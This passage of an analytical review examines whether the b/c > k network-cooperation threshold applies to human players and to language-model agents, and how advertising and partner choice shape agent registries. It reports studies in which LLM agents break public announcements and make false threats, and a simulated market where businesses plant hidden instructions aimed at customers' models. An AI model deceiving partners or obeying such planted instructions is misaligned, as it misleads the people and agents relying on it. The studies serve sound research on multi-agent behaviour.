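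Shuffling the players on a ring therefore prevents cooperators from clustering and stops players from reciprocating what a neighbour did in the last round. The decline of cooperation in the shuffled groups shows that fixed neighbours matter, but not whether this is because of clustering or reciprocity.

The agreement with the formula doesn't settle it either, because reciprocity can lead to the same formula without anyone copying anyone's success. Suppose each of a player's k neighbours cooperates with a probability equal to the share of its own neighbours that cooperated in the last round. By cooperating instead of defecting, the player raises each of those probabilities by 1/k, so it can expect one additional helper in the next round. That helper is worth b, and the player gives up ck. A player who looks one round ahead therefore gains by cooperating if b/c > k. This rule of behaviour is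 invented, and real people respond less strongly. If they respond half as strongly, b/c has to exceed 2k.

Rand and colleagues suggest an even simpler reason the threshold could hold for people. When b/c exceeds k, the benefit from one cooperating neighbour covers the whole cost of cooperating. With k = 4, c = 1 and b = 6, a cooperator with a single cooperating neighbour earns 6 − 4 = 2. With b = 3 it earns −1, which is less than the zero it would earn if everybody defected. So people who are willing to cooperate as long as it leaves them no worse off than general defection will also behave differently on the two sides of the threshold.

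Rand and colleagues argue against reciprocity as the explanation because cooperation also collapsed among the players with unfavourable numbers, and in most earlier experiments, even though those players had fixed neighbours too. Familiarity alone is therefore not enough, but reciprocity could still explain the result if it is worthwhile only when the benefit is large and the neighbours are few.

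An experiment could separate the two explanations by showing players what their neighbours did but not what they earned. Players could then still reciprocate, but they couldn't copy the successful. Several earlier experiments hid the payoffs, but none had a ratio above k, so both explanations predict the decline they found.

### 1,229 students on two networks

In the largest of these experiments, the type of network made no difference to cooperation. *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues, 2012) describes how 1,229 students from 42 schools in Aragón, Spain, played over the web at the same time. Of these, 625 were on a square grid with four neighbours each. The other 604 were on a network where players had between 2 and 16 neighbours, with many poorly connected players and a few hubs.

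When two neighbours both cooperated, each earned 7. A defector earned 10 from a cooperator, and all other payoffs were 0. Cooperating therefore cost a player 3 if the neighbour cooperated and nothing if the neighbour defected. In a donation game the cost c is the same in both cases, so this was not a donation game, and there is no single b/c to compare with k.

A more general condition exists, however, and Rand and colleagues used it to compare earlier experiments. Let R be the payoff when both cooperate, P the payoff when both defect, T the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, and S the payoff for cooperating with a defector. Cooperation should succeed if

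(T + R − P − S)/(T + P − R − S) > k.

In the donation game, the left-hand side reduces to b/c. In the students' game it is 17/3, or about 5.67, which exceeds both the four neighbours on the grid and the mean of 3.1 neighbours on the uneven network. So the experiment could not test b/c > k itself, but according to the generalised form, cooperation should have done well on both networks.

The threshold did not hold for the students. About 60 per cent of them cooperated at first, but the share soon fell to 40 per cent and then drifted down to about 30. The curves for the two networks are nearly identical. Such declines are common on fixed networks. In *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, cooperation fell from about 70 per cent to 43 per cent over 15 rounds in groups that could not change their connections.

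The students' choices suggest why the shape of the network had no effect. Students who had just cooperated were more likely to do so again when many of their neighbours had cooperated. Those who had just defected were no more likely to cooperate when many neighbours had, and if anything were a little less likely. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues call this "moody" conditional cooperation. The students could see their neighbours' earnings, but those earnings did not help to predict what the students did next. In theory, network reciprocity depends on players copying their more successful neighbours, which the students were not doing.

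This also counts against one of Rand and colleagues' suggestions, that people who see their neighbours' payoffs may attend to those instead of reciprocating, because the students saw those payoffs and apparently ignored them.

The test made hubs look less successful than the theory requires, because the screen rescaled each neighbour's earnings to the viewer's own number of neighbours. A hub with 16 partners therefore looked no richer than a player with two partners who earned the same amount per partner. In simulations, uneven networks help cooperation when agents respond to total payoffs, but the students never saw the totals. However, they ignored the payoffs they did see, so showing them the totals would probably not have changed much.

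In a second phase, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues shuffled the neighbours every round, and cooperation was low from the start. The same students had already played 51 rounds, and disappointment from those rounds may have made them less willing to cooperate.

Rand and colleagues fairly object that each network was run only once, giving two independent observations in all, and that 17- and 18-year-olds may experiment more than older players. Still, cooperation on the grid fell by half, even though people there should have passed the threshold by some margin. One good experiment, on rings, supports the rule, and one large result counts against it.

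### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the ring

In *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among Large Language Model agents*, Han, Battu and colleagues (2024) repeated the ring experiments with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Both models are now several generations old, and the results are mainly of historical interest. The agents received the same instructions as the human players, plus the line "Pretend you are a human". Han and colleagues ran each setting five times, with eight agents in the long game and 25 in the short one.

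GPT-3.5 cooperated about half of the time in all nine combinations, so it showed no threshold. Its cooperation also rose and fell in a two-round cycle, which the human players' cooperation never did.

In the long game, with k = 2 and b/c = 6, GPT-4 cooperated more in the shuffled groups than on the fixed ring, the reverse of the human result. In the short game, it cooperated a great deal with two neighbours, particularly when b/c exceeded k, and much less as k rose. Han and colleagues describe these results inconsistently. They write in their abstract that the models do not adjust to network structure, but in their discussion that GPT-4 tends to cooperate whenever b/c is at least k.

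Even if GPT-4 followed something like the rule, clustering did not make its cooperators successful. Its defectors earned significantly more than its cooperators both above and below the threshold, whereas among people the defectors' lead was no longer significant above it. The phrase "at least k" would fit a player who checks whether the benefit from one cooperating neighbour covers the cost of cooperating, since the two are equal at b/c = k. A language model can calculate this from the instructions before the first round.

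GPT-4 did react to its neighbours in a separate test, where Han and colleagues surrounded an agent with four scripted neighbours. All four cooperated for five rounds, then some began to defect. When three defected, GPT-4 almost stopped cooperating. So its behaviour on the ring could reflect reciprocity, arithmetic or a general willingness to cooperate, and the experiment does not show which.

Some newer models hardly respond to whether a partner stays. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* gives these totals for 100 rounds:

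| Player | Fixed partner | Shuffled partners |
|---|---|---|
| People (average) | 212 | 157 |
| Qwen | 300 | 300 |
| Falcon | 293 | 285 |
| Gemma | 289 | 270 |
| Llama | 240 | 233 |
| Phi | 177 | 248 |

Qwen cooperated in every round of both settings. Cooperation among agents like this survives without clusters or reciprocity, because nothing in their behaviour makes it decline. A defector would find them easy to exploit. Phi, like GPT-4 on the ring, did better when its partners changed.

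### Open-weight models on the students' networks

In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) replaced the students with language models but kept the same two networks, payoffs and sequence of shuffled neighbours. They called the two actions "green" and "brown" to make the models less likely to recognise a famous game, and told each agent to maximise its own earnings.

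Nine open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, first played on the grid, and their behaviour varied widely. Qwen3 cooperated most. Versions of Llama from which other developers had removed part of the safety training also behaved differently from the originals. Llama 4 came closest to the students' average, and Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues used it for everything that followed. The table gives the average share of rounds in which a player cooperated, with the standard deviation between players in brackets.

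| Network | Students | Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, fixed neighbours | 36.8% (17.0) | 29.1% (6.9) |
| Grid, shuffled neighbours | 29.2% (20.9) | 23.8% (4.7) |
| Uneven network, fixed neighbours | 40.5% (15.8) | 31.4% (14.8) |
| Uneven network, shuffled neighbours | 32.2% (20.9) | 36.1% (8.9) |

Llama 4's cooperation fell early and then stabilised, as the students' did, and the shape of fixed networks made little difference. The averages on the grid were close partly because the researchers picked this model out of nine for its match with the students. The absence of a network effect is better evidence of similarity, because they did not choose the model for that.

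Fixed neighbours had no consistent effect on Llama 4. Its agents cooperated more with them on the grid and less with them on the uneven network, while the students cooperated more with them on both. The agents also varied less than the students, especially on the grid, where few of them cooperated much more or less than the average. Although average cooperation was similar, the agents and students responded differently to their neighbours. On the grid, the relation between neighbours' cooperation and a player's willingness to cooperate after defecting had opposite slopes for the two groups.

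Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues report that it mattered a great deal whether the instructions said the neighbours were human. An agent in a registry would normally know that it is dealing with other software, so these rates may not apply there.

The experiment has the same limits as the students' experiment as a test of the static threshold. Its payoffs contain no b/c ratio, and it could not locate a threshold because the payoffs and the number of neighbours, four, were fixed. Under the generalised condition, cooperation should succeed because 5.67 exceeds 4, but Llama 4 cooperated in fewer than a third of rounds.

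### Agents with personalities

In *NetworkGames*, Qiu (2025) gave each of 50 agents, all running on a small version of Llama 3.2, one of the 16 Myers-Briggs personality types. Unlike the players in the other network experiments, these agents could cooperate with one neighbour and defect against another. Two cooperators earned 3 each and two defectors earned 1 each. If only one defected, the defector earned 5 and the cooperator got nothing.

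Over 20 rounds, both sides cooperated on 47.8 per cent of links in a regular network where everyone had four neighbours. The figure was 45.6 per cent in small-world networks with a few links rerouted at random, 36.7 per cent in those with many, and 42.0 per cent in a scale-free network. For these payoffs the generalised condition gives 7/3 (about 2.33), well below four neighbours. According to the theory, cooperation should therefore have failed on the regular network, but both sides cooperated on nearly half of its links.

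Qiu attributes the differences to clustering, arguing that tightly knit neighbourhoods protect cooperators and long-range links let exploiters in. The measured clustering does not fit this explanation well. The regular network had slightly more cooperation than the lightly rewired one, but its clustering coefficient, which measures how often an agent's neighbours are neighbours of each other, was lower (0.09 versus 0.34).

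Personality affected cooperation far more than network shape did. In games between pairs, agents with "feeling" personalities cooperated 76 per cent of the time and agents with "thinking" ones 22 per cent. When Qiu assigned a sociable, caring type to the best-connected tenth of a scale-free network, the share of mutually cooperative links rose from 44 to 67 per cent. The share fell to 28 per cent with a commanding, goal-driven type in the same positions. Some of this effect is arithmetic, because hubs take part in many links and so their own choices count heavily in the total.

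Qiu also removed information from the agents' instructions. Removing the record of individual neighbours' past actions hardly changed cooperation, but removing the summary of the whole neighbourhood's behaviour reduced it from about 45 to 25 per cent. This suggests conformity to the neighbourhood more than direct reciprocity with individual neighbours.

### When prompts or strategies can spread

The threshold concerns which strategies spread, but in the language model experiments described so far, strategies don't spread. A Llama agent that earns little keeps the same model and instructions in the next round. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies* does let strategies spread. Its 50 agents, all running GPT-4o, follow strategies written as prompts in English, French or Hindi, and the prompts reproduce and mutate over 100 generations.

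Cooperation persisted on every network and was highest on scale-free networks. It fluctuated widely on the star and fully connected networks, the two where more cooperative agents did not tend to have higher fitness. This partly agrees with the theory of weak selection, in which neither network can favour cooperation, however large the benefit. But populations prompted in Hindi drifted towards defection, and those prompted in French were the least stable. Neither b/c nor k explains these differences.

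de Curto and de Zarza likewise built evolutionary update rules into societies of up to 80 language-model agents. They conclude that the agents needed these rules in order to coordinate, and that the network then changed how much they cooperated. Both studies point towards the update rule as the thing to look at. Language models in a registry will show network reciprocity if somebody copies the successful ones onto neighbouring positions, and there is little reason to expect it otherwise.

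### Agents that learn from their own payoffs

Many agents don't copy others but try something, see what it earns, and adjust. The simplest rule of this type is myopic best response, under which an agent takes the action with the highest payoff given what its neighbours are doing now. In the donation game, defecting earns ck more than cooperating whatever the neighbours do. Once every agent has had a turn to update, nobody cooperates, regardless of b or the shape of the network.

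Occasional mistakes do not restore the threshold. In a common model of such mistakes, an agent with k neighbours cooperates with probability 1/(1 + e^(ck/n)), where n measures how noisy the choice is. With c = 1 and n = 4, agents with four neighbours cooperate 27 per cent of the time and agents with 20 neighbours less than 1 per cent. Cooperation still falls as the number of neighbours rises, but a larger benefit does not increase it.

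Under aspiration dynamics, an agent compares its payoff with a level that it considers good enough. If the payoff falls short, the agent is more likely to switch to the other action. It needs no information about anyone else's earnings. Suppose first that selection is weak, so that payoffs affect switching only slightly. Agents then switch back and forth almost at random, about half of them cooperate at any time, and a cooperator has no more cooperating neighbours than a defector has. The average payoffs are:

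- cooperator: k(b/2 − c)
- defector: kb/2

The cooperator again earns ck less than the defector, so it is dissatisfied slightly more often, and the share of cooperators settles slightly below one half on any network and for any benefit. A higher aspiration makes both types switch more by the same amount, so it doesn't change the comparison. Cooperation fails less badly than under copying, where the losing strategy disappears. Nearly half of the agents go on cooperating, but only because payoffs have little effect on what they do.

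Under death-birth updating, a cooperator has one extra helper because each copy appears next to the original. An agent that switches strategy because of its own payoff may do so anywhere, near cooperators or not, so cooperators no longer have the extra helper but still give up ck in payoff.

With strong selection, aspirations can bring back a threshold near k, by the route that Rand and colleagues suggested. Suppose an agent repeats its action whenever it earns more than some small positive amount, and otherwise switches. With k = 4 and c = 1, two neighbouring cooperators surrounded by defectors earn b − 4 each. They keep cooperating at b = 5, where they earn 1, but switch to defecting at b = 3, where they earn −1. The pair survives if b/c exceeds k by at least a small margin.

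For these agents, a pair of cooperators is enough to sustain cooperation when b/c > k, but larger groups can survive at lower ratios. Four cooperators in a square on a grid have two cooperating neighbours each, so at b = 3 they each earn 6 − 4 = 2 and keep cooperating. If the agents' aspirations rise with experience, a payoff that satisfied them early on may not satisfy them later.

### Q-learning

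Q-learning is a standard form of reinforcement learning. The agent keeps an estimate of how valuable each action is in each situation. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate, and now and then tries another. After each round it corrects the estimate for what it just did:

new estimate = old estimate + α(payoff + γ × best estimate for the next situation − old estimate).

Here α sets how fast the agent learns, and γ, between 0 and 1, how much the future counts.

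The result depends on which situations the agent can tell apart. Suppose it sees only one situation, so it has one estimate of the payoff from cooperating and one of the payoff from defecting. As long as its neighbours' behaviour does not depend on its own, defecting brings ck more per round, and the estimates will come to reflect that. This may take longer if the agent happens to try cooperating when its neighbours are cooperating. In the long run, the agent defects at any ratio of benefit to cost, as an agent that follows best response does.

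A learner that remembers the last round can do better if its neighbours remember it too. If each neighbour repeats what the learner did to it in the previous round, a learner that cooperates with a neighbour gives up c now and receives b one round later, discounted to γb. The learner gains if b/c > 1/γ. With b = 3 and c = 1, any γ above one third is enough. This condition doesn't depend on the number of neighbours, because the learner deals with each one separately.

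If a learner must take the same action towards all k neighbours, as players on the ring had to, and the neighbours respond to the share of cooperation around them, as in the earlier calculation, then cooperating costs ck and brings one additional helper in the next round, worth γb. Counting only that round, the learner gains if b/c > k/γ. The number of neighbours can therefore matter to learners too, for a reason unrelated to clusters of copied strategies.

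Under these conditions, a learner does better by cooperating if its neighbours already reciprocate. But the conditions don't guarantee that a population of learners will learn to reciprocate. Early on, no agent reciprocates, so one that tries cooperating gets the same bad result as the agent that remembers nothing.

An agent in a registry usually deals with its clients one at a time, so it can run the checks for a client that has treated it well and skip them for another. This makes its situation closer to the case in which k doesn't matter. The static threshold would then not describe how such an agent learns, even on a network that never changed. It would apply only to the slower process in which operators replace their agents with copies of successful partners.

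## What do AI agents say about themselves, and whom do they choose?

Advertising can sustain cooperation only if cooperators promote themselves more strongly than defectors and agents looking for partners respond. Researchers have measured the response fairly well, mostly by editing descriptions of tools and counting how often a language model picks them. There is less evidence on which agents promote themselves more, and it comes mainly from games in which language models announce what they will do and then act.

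### Announcing one dish and ordering another

In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), groups of five language-model agents played ten rounds of a game. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement, saw the others' announcements and then chose its action. The announcements were not binding and did not directly affect payoffs. After each round, the agents saw what everyone had done and gave one another trust scores. The study tested GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6 in six games, with 20 trials of each setting.

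One of the games, the diner's dilemma, is close to the donation game. Five diners split a bill equally. An expensive dish is worth 10 to the person eating it and costs 8, while a cheap dish is worth 5 and costs 2. A diner who orders the cheap dish loses 5 in enjoyment and saves 1.2 on their own share of the bill, a net loss of 3.8. Their choice saves the other four diners 1.2 each, or 4.8 in total. Ordering the cheap dish is therefore cooperation, with a benefit-to-cost ratio of about 1.26. Each diner earns 3 if everyone orders the cheap dish and 2 if nobody does.

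| Five agents running on | Usual announcement | Usual order | Announcements broken | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | cheap | expensive | 96.7% | 2.00 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | expensive | cheap | 98.4% | 2.99 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | cheap at first, then mostly expensive | expensive | 26.7% | 2.00 |

A searcher that picked partners by their announcements would choose GPT-5.2 agents, which defect, over Llama agents, which cooperate. If each announcement of a cheap dish counts as an advertisement, defectors advertised far more than cooperators.

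The agents' private plans suggest that few of these broken announcements were changes of mind. In the settings where agents broke their announcements most often, they had planned over 90 per cent of these breaches before announcing anything. Shi and colleagues caution that a written plan may not reflect what drives a model's choice.

No model was consistently honest or dishonest. Claude broke 62 per cent of its announcements in a game where somebody has to volunteer, but none in a game where misleading the others gains nothing because everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group. Llama's rate ranged from 10 to 99 per cent across games. An agent's honesty in one kind of task is therefore weak evidence of its honesty in another.

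Some agents also became more honest over time without becoming more cooperative. When one Claude agent joined four GPT-5.2 agents in the diner's dilemma, both models began by announcing cheap dishes and ordering expensive ones. By the fourth round they still ordered expensive dishes but announced them truthfully, and their trust in one another had risen from about 1.3 to 4 on a five-point scale. In a game about contributing to a common pool, GPT-5.2 agents went from breaking 97 per cent of their announcements to breaking almost none, while their payoffs settled at what players earn when nobody contributes. An agent can truthfully announce that it will defect, so a registry that rewarded accuracy alone would not necessarily reward cooperation.

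In mixed groups, models that took announcements seriously could earn less than the others. In the diner's dilemma, a single Llama agent that announced first earned 0.02 per round, while the four Claude agents in its group earned 2.62. Shi and colleagues attribute this to Llama ordering the cheap meal when the Claude agents announced that they would, and the Claude agents ordering the expensive one anyway. However, two Llama agents grouped with three GPT-5.2 agents earned 2.85 more per round than the GPT agents did.

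### Threats that agents did not carry out

In another experiment, agents mostly misled one another about whom they would attack. Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026), in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, placed 20 GPT-5 mini agents on a random network, each with about five neighbours. The agents built up industry and military strength, could attack one neighbour per turn, and drew on a shared biosphere; if it ran out, they all lost. The researchers falsely told the agents that green industry would restore the biosphere.

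In some runs, each agent declared whether it would attack on the next turn, and whom. Bhandary and colleagues compared about 18,700 declarations with what the agents then did. They found that 44 per cent were false when agents had no permission to lie, and 65 per cent when the instructions said that lying was allowed. Some of these agents may have changed their minds rather than lied, because a neighbour that looked weak at the time of the declaration could have armed itself a turn later.

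Most false declarations were threats that an agent did not carry out or attacks that it redirected to a different neighbour. Only 0.4 to 2 per cent of all declarations were promises of peace followed by an attack, but that share may be low because agents seldom promised peace.

Some agents also saw a record of how truthful each neighbour had been. This left the overall rate of false declarations largely unchanged but made broken promises of peace even rarer. With declarations, the biosphere collapsed in 7 per cent of runs instead of 40 per cent, but the share of agents that survived also fell, from 65 to 35 per cent.

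GPT-5.2 overstated how cooperative it would be at dinner, while GPT-5 mini overstated how aggressive it would be in a fight. Both false claims could influence others in the speaker's favour. In a registry, an agent benefits from claiming to be helpful and careful, and a defector has at least as much reason to claim this as a cooperator does.

Neither experiment measured whether cooperative agents advertise more than defectors when advertising can win them partners, because the agents could not choose partners in either one. Studies of edited tool descriptions don't measure this either, because researchers wrote the descriptions and assigned them to tools. The values of R_C and R_D in the advertising model are therefore still assumptions when applied to language models.

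### Overstated skill

Agents can also mislead by being wrong about themselves. Mittal considers such sincere errors the typical false claim and argues that language models judge their own competence poorly, though he offers no new measurements. These errors also compound when agents delegate to one another. If three agents in a chain are each right 85 per cent of the time and nobody catches a mistake, the final answer is right only about 61 per cent of the time.

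Self-assessment matters most where agents compete on it directly. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook on agent systems, describes auctions in which agents bid for a task by stating their expected completion time, price and confidence. An agent that overrates itself will win more of these auctions than it should.

Overconfidence would change the comparison between cooperators and defectors only if one group overrated itself more than the other, and defectors might. An agent that checks its work finds some of its own mistakes and has grounds to lower its stated confidence, while one that skips the checks never learns how often it fails. If agents report what they have learned about themselves, a cooperator's carefulness could weaken its advertising. This is a conjecture, and testing it would require comparing the stated confidence of agents that do and do not check their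 work.

### How far a description moves the choice

An agent choosing another agent usually reads its advertising directly. *We Have All the Cards* (2026) describes how, in A2A, the client puts the free text of agent cards into its language model's input and then decides whether to call the agent. The model receives facts and promotion together in the same input.

Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, tested how much a tool's description affects whether models choose it. They took 258 requests that each needed one tool and added a second tool that worked identically but had an edited description. They ran every request with the tools in both orders, because models often favour whichever comes first. When the descriptions were identical, GPT-4.1 correctly used the first tool in 80 per cent of cases and the second in 14 per cent.

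Adding one unsupported sentence to a tool's description led both GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B to use it more than seven times as often as an otherwise identical tool. Combining edits raised this to 12 times with GPT-4.1 and 11 times with Qwen. Across ten models, the strongest single edit beat the original description by 82 to 7 per cent. Reasoning before answering did not prevent the effect. OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model, never correctly used the original tool in that comparison.

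These edits combined several changes, including extra length and examples that might help a model use the tool. *Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026) separated praise from information by testing praise that contained no numbers and no claims about what the tool could do. Wang had two small models, GPT-5.4 nano and GPT-5.4 mini, choose between pairs of tools across a range of applications. Combining four kinds of praise raised the share of trials in which the model picked the praised tool by 44 percentage points for nano and 43 for mini. In applications that Wang held back until he had finalized his analysis, the gains were 35 and 31 points.

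A checkable specification did about as well as one phrase of praise. For nano, the specification added 28 points and the phrase added 31. This is a problem for honest signalling, because a supplier gains no more from a specific, true claim than a rival gains from a boast, even though a client could hold the supplier to the claim.

### The same effect can help either type

In the advertising model, a searcher picks an agent with probability proportional to that agent's advertising intensity. We can therefore treat each experimental advantage as a ratio of intensities and calculate what would happen if only one type of agent used the stronger description. The table shows the results for a population in which half the agents cooperate. Wang's figures are odds ratios. Applying any of these results to a registry with many candidates assumes that the same ratio holds there.

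| Chooser | Advantage of the stronger description | Threshold for b/c if only cooperators use it | Searches that find a cooperator if only defectors use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 12 to 1 | 1.09 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11 to 1 | 1.10 | 8% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 23 to 1 | 1.05 | 4% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 10 to 1 | 1.11 | 9% |

If only cooperators used the stronger description, almost any benefit above the cost would satisfy the threshold. With b = 3 and c = 1, cooperators would need an initial share of only about 5 per cent when GPT-4.1 chooses. If only defectors used it, no benefit would be large enough. If both used it, the two intensities would be equal, half of searches would find a cooperator, and again no benefit would be large enough. A chooser that accepts every claim amplifies any difference between R_C and R_D, so it helps cooperators only if R_C is larger.

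Wang shows why both types can be expected to use it. Suppose two tools share a registry's traffic equally. If one adds praise and the other does not, the plain tool's share falls to 1/(1 + κ), where κ is the factor by which praise multiplies the odds of being picked. By adding praise too, the plain tool gets its half back. The gain, as a fraction of that half, is

(κ − 1)/(κ + 1).

The gain is 0.92 for nano (κ about 23) and 0.82 for mini (κ about 10). Praise is therefore worth adding unless it costs more than 80 or 90 per cent of a tool's normal traffic is worth, and writing a few phrases costs almost nothing. Once every tool has praise, no provider has an advantage. Wang describes this as a prisoner's dilemma among providers. If praise became expensive, cooperators would stop paying for it before defectors did, as with any flat fee.

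### Choosers with something else to go on

Praise mattered less when the descriptions gave the model a clear reason to choose. Wang paired suitable tools with praised but unsuitable ones. Neither model ever picked a praised tool that covered the wrong region or language. But when the praised tool's numerical limit was too low, such as a 5 MB cap for a 300 MB file, praise raised nano's wrong picks from 16 to 51 per cent and mini's from 0 to 21 per cent.

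Showing the limits in structured fields, with no sales text, raised nano's correct picks from 49 to 88 per cent. Most of that gain came from removing the sales text, since nano picked correctly in 84 per cent of cases when the same limits appeared in ordinary prose without it.

Other defences had uneven effects. In an exploratory study of five models, a "Sponsored" label reduced the promoted tool's share of selections by 26 to 34 percentage points in four of them. Warning the models in their instructions that some tools were commercial partners changed the behaviour of only one, Claude Sonnet 4.6.

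None of this would help much in telling a cooperator from a capable defector, because both can truthfully list the same skills, regions and limits. To the chooser, they look like the identical tools that Faghih and colleagues tested, and unsupported claims had their largest effects when the tools were identical.

### Simulated markets

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) is a simulated market built at Microsoft, in which customers' agents search for restaurants or building contractors, question the businesses' agents, receive offers and pay. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses. A customer gains only if the purchase includes everything requested, and gains more if the price is low.

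Bansal and colleagues let some businesses add hidden instructions aimed at the customer's model, or false claims such as invented awards and reviews, to their descriptions. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted, and the dishonest business typically received less than one payment out of a possible three. The tactics had almost no effect on Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4o and two small open-weight models were much easier to mislead, and the dishonest business often received every payment when it used hidden instructions.

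GPT-4.1 thus resisted false claims in this market, although it had used a tool with an edited description 12 times as often as an otherwise identical tool. The tasks differ in several ways, but one likely reason for the different results is that the customers' agents could ask about prices and amenities, while the model choosing between tools had only their descriptions. How much advertising affects a model's choices seems to depend on what other information the model can get.

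These results imply very different levels of stubbornness, the probability p that a searcher ignores advertising. When only one of Wang's two tools carried praise, nano picked the plain one in 4 per cent of trials and mini in 10 per cent. If searches that ignore praise split evenly between the tools, p is at most 8 per cent for nano and 20 per cent for mini. For Sonnet 4.5 in the market, p was close to one, at least for the claims Bansal and colleagues tried.

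High stubbornness protects clients from false claims, but it also stops advertising from helping cooperators. With b = 3 and c = 1, advertising cannot sustain cooperation once p exceeds two thirds, even if no defectors advertise. Better language models might therefore make the advertising threshold less relevant without making cooperation easier.

How quickly a business replied mattered more in the marketplace than anything it wrote. Every model strongly favoured the first offer it received, accepting it in 60 to 100 per cent of cases, and almost never took the third. Bansal and colleagues estimate that answering first was worth 10 to 30 times as much as answering later. In a registry, this preference would favour agents with computing time to spare, and a defector saves computing time by skipping its checks.

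When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total gains fell by 4 per cent with GPT-4o and by 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. No agent learned from earlier purchases and no business copied a successful rival, so the simulation shows whom agents choose but not which strategies would spread.

A later simulation, *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025), had language models bid for work over many rounds. The two most successful models each took about 15 per cent of the market. GPT-OSS-120B, which had the largest share, won by undercutting its rivals, while Gemini 2.5 spent 13 per cent of its rounds on training to build a reputation. A low price is also a kind of advertisement, and a defector can offer one more easily because it doesn't pay for the checks.

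One result favours cooperators. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) studies credence goods, which are services such as car repairs whose quality a buyer cannot easily judge even afterwards. It reports a finding by Erlei (2025) that human experts who cared about their clients could out-compete selfish ones by delegating their decisions to a language-model agent with a transparent, written objective. Clients could then see the experts' good intentions in that objective. An agent card does not let clients inspect an agent's objective in this way, because A2A treats the agent behind the card as opaque.

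### Agents that add and drop partners

Language models can also change their links according to how partners behave. Fardnia, Seyedin and colleagues (2025), in *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI*, gave each of eight agents $1.00 and had them play 16 rounds on a changing network. An agent that cooperated paid $0.05 per partner, and each partner received $0.10, so the benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) was 2. After each round, agents could drop a partner or add a new one, knowing what that agent had just done.

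The agents ran on small, older models: versions of Llama 3, Mistral, Gemma 3 and Phi-3. The table shows how often they cooperated when all eight agents ran on the same model. The networks started out as small-world, scale-free or random.

| Model | Small-world | Scale-free | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3 | 100% | 100% | 86% |
| Gemma 3 | 19% | 47% | 76% |
| Phi-3 | 32% | 40% | 43% |

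The static threshold would rule out cooperation here. In groups that mixed all four models, Fardnia and colleagues report an average of 2.5 to 6.5 partners per agent, always above the benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) of 2. Correcting for small populations raises the threshold further. With eight agents and an average of 2.5 partners, b/c would have to exceed 5, and with four or more partners no benefit would be enough. By the last round, the averages were 5 or higher on all three networks. Yet in these mixed groups Mistral cooperated at least 94 per cent of the time and Llama 3 at least 87 per cent.

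No agent copied a successful neighbour in this experiment, so network reciprocity could not operate. Partner choice is also a weak explanation, because the all-Mistral groups had no defectors to drop. The most likely explanation is that training had disposed Mistral and Llama 3 to cooperate in a game described like this one. Phi-3 had the same opportunities to gain and lose partners but cooperated less than half the time.

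Instructions also had a large effect. Agents cooperated 65 per cent of the time under neutral instructions and 93 per cent when told to maximise the wealth of society. They cooperated 89 per cent of the time even when told to maximise their own wealth.

In the mixed groups, cooperation was highest on the random network, which began with the fewest links, and lowest on the small-world network, which began with the most. The budget rule, under which agents that ran short of money had to defect, is a simpler explanation for this ordering than the static threshold, which also seems to predict it. An agent with six partners pays $0.30 a round to cooperate, so it can afford only three rounds if nobody reciprocates.

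Cooperation went together with more links. When all the agents ran on Mistral or Llama 3, the average number of partners tended to grow, while groups of Gemma 3 agents lost links. This resembles the advantage that cooperators need in the advertising model, but here it came from observed behaviour. An agent deciding whether to add a partner knew the other agent's last action and had no self-description to read.

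### Learning which partners to keep

A trained disposition stays fixed during the game. *Q-Learning–Driven Adaptive Rewiring for Cooperative Control in Heterogeneous Networks* (Weng and Lee, 2025) studies simpler agents that start with no settled strategy and learn both how to treat each partner and when to leave. Each agent keeps separate estimates for each neighbour, so it can cooperate with one and defect against another. It remembers whether both, one or neither of the pair cooperated in the last round.

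After a set number of rounds, an agent that cooperated with a neighbour who defected may break the link. It compares its learned estimates of the value of keeping and breaking the link, based on the payoffs it has accumulated since it last had this choice. The learning rule is the same as for actions, but the longer period lets an agent distinguish a partner that usually cooperates from one that repeatedly exploits it.

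Weng and Lee found that agents cooperated most when they could rewire their connections freely. Cooperators then quickly formed clusters and separated themselves from defectors. When agents had to wait a long time between chances to rewire, cooperation improved gradually as they gained experience. Intermediate waits suppressed cooperation in some games. The Q-learning agents also cooperated more than agents following an older rule, which reacts to whether a recent payoff was satisfactory and doesn't estimate future ones. This advantage was largest at intermediate waits, where judging a relationship over the long term matters most.

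The payoffs favoured cooperation from the start. Converted to the donation game, b/c was at least 4.3, above the average of four partners per agent. The agents also valued the next round at 90 per cent of the current one, so if their neighbours reciprocated, they would gain by cooperating whenever b/c exceeded about 1.1. Partner selection therefore made cooperation more likely in a game where agents could already gain by learning to reciprocate.

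The agents learned when to leave a partner, but Weng and Lee programmed the rule for choosing the next one. An agent that has cooperated more than half the time counts as a cooperator and looks for other cooperators, while defectors look for defectors. This rule sorts the population by behaviour, which advertising alone does not do. It requires a truthful count of each candidate's past actions.

If cooperators and defectors made the same claims, a learner that saw only self-descriptions could not use them to predict payoffs. With enough experience, it should come to ignore them. Its stubbornness would rise towards one, and it would come to choose among new partners at random until it had dealt with them itself.

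## What do open registries contain, and do they fit the models?

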